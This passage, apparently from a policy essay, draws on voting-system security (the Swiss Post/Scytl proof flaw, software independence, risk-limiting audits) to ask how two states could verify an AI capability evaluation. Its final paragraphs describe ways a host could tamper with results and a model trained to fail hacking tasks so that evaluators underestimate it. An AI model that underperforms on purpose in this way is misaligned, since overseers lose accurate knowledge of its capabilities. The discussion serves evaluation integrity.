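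Smartmatic's VSR1 2.1 followed in November 2025, and five more systems were in testing in early 2026, according to the Election Assistance Commission (2026). The commission also reports that a new federal law requires penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a system. Hart InterCivic announced in *Virginia and Hart Celebrate a New VVSG 2.0 Chapter with Verity Vanguard* that six places in Virginia would first use its system in November 2026. The commission was already reviewing version 2.1 of the guidelines in October, according to ES&S's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

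AI evaluation could not work at this speed. A harness specified in February 2021 would predate ChatGPT by almost two years.

### A Swiss flaw that outsiders found

In February 2019 Swiss Post published the source code of a new internet voting system, made by the Spanish company Scytl, and invited hackers to attack it. Within weeks Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague found a flaw that would have let an insider change votes without detection. Other researchers found it independently.

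The flaw was in the part of the system that keeps votes secret. Several servers in turn shuffle the encrypted votes and re-encrypt them so that nobody can link a vote to a voter. Each server must also supply a mathematical proof that it has not changed the votes. The proof relies on constants that should have no known relation to one another, but Scytl's code did not require the server to show how it had chosen them. Someone who controlled a server and knew of a relation between its constants could replace votes and still produce a proof that passed every check. Dual_EC_DRBG had the same weakness, and generating the constants jointly, as proposed for the harness, would work here too.

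Earlier expert reviews had not kept the flaw out of the published code. Swiss Post said that Scytl had not fully corrected the error after it was identified in 2017. It also stressed that an attacker would need control of its computers and help from insiders. But the proofs existed so that voters would not have to trust those insiders. Swiss Post withdrew the system after researchers found more flaws, including one in the version already in use. Trials resumed in 2023 with a redesigned system whose code is public.

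The two states could publish the harness core in the same way and keep the tasks secret. Outsiders who examined the core would have no duty to either government, and some would want to embarrass both.

### Results that do not depend on software

Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack of NIST proposed a different approach in 2006. They call a voting system *software-independent* if an undetected change or error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change or error in the result. The software may still contain flaws that nobody has found, but if a flaw changes the result, there must be a way to detect that change.

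A touchscreen without paper fails this test because its software wrote the only record of the votes. A scanner that counts hand-marked paper ballots passes because people can count the ballots again. Rivest and Wack call a system *strongly* software-independent if officials can also correct the error without holding a new election, which the paper ballots allow. In December 2006, an advisory committee chose software independence as a requirement for future American standards, and VVSG 2.0 includes it.

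Paper records help only if people check them, and even then they can mislead. David Wagner told the House committee in 2007 that 27 states used paper records that voters could verify, but only 13 of those states audited them. In Ohio, researchers showed that malicious code on an ES&S touchscreen could change votes even when voters watched the paper record.

A *risk-limiting audit* uses a random sample of paper ballots to decide whether officials need to count them all by hand. Its risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong winner. Suppose a machine reports that Alice beat Bob by 60% to 40%, and the risk limit is 10%. The auditors start with the number 1 and draw ballots at random:

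- For each vote for Alice, they multiply the number by 1.2, which is her reported share divided by one half.
- For each vote for Bob, they multiply it by 0.8, which is his reported share divided by one half.
- If the number reaches 10, they confirm the result. If it does not, they eventually count every ballot.

If 69 of the first 115 ballots are for Alice, the number is 1.2⁶⁹ × 0.8⁴⁶, or about 10.1, and the audit can stop. If Alice had actually tied or lost, the number would have at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 10. A closer result needs a larger sample. If the machine had reported 52% to 48%, the auditors would typically need about 2,900 ballots. The method assumes that the paper ballots are genuine and that nobody has added or removed any.

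### What could replace the paper ballot

The closest equivalent in an AI evaluation is the model's stored answers. In many hacking tasks the answer is a short secret string, so all 500 answers would fit on a few printed sheets. Engineers from both states could compare these with the answer key by hand in the host's building.

If each answer takes an expert an hour to mark, the states could check a sample. Suppose the tool reports 92 solved tasks, eight below the threshold. If the model had actually reached the threshold, the tool must have marked at least eight right answers wrong. Experts who re-mark 102 of the 408 reported failures, chosen at random, would then have at least a 90% chance of finding one of those errors. This would make the scoring software-independent, since a corrupt tool could not change the result without leaving evidence that people could find.

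However, the printed answers are not software-independent. A voter can check the paper against the choice she made, but nobody knows what the model should have written. Before anything reached the printer, the host's software could have replaced a right answer, slowed the model until it ran out of time, or sent the tasks to a weaker model. A passive splitter could give both states a copy of the text before either harness handled it, but the text would still come from the host's machines.

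Replaying recorded runs can reveal some of this tampering, but a replay may repeat the same fault because it is another computation. The weights are a more complete record of the model than its answers, and a hash can show that nobody has changed them. But nobody can tell from the weights alone how many tasks the model can solve. To find out, the states have to run the model, which requires the software they wanted to check.

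Paper ballots also settle an election because the votes are what officials want to count, whereas the tasks a model solves are only evidence of its ability. If a host has trained its model to fail hacking tasks, the two states could regrade all 500 answers by hand, agree on every one, and still underestimate what the model can do.
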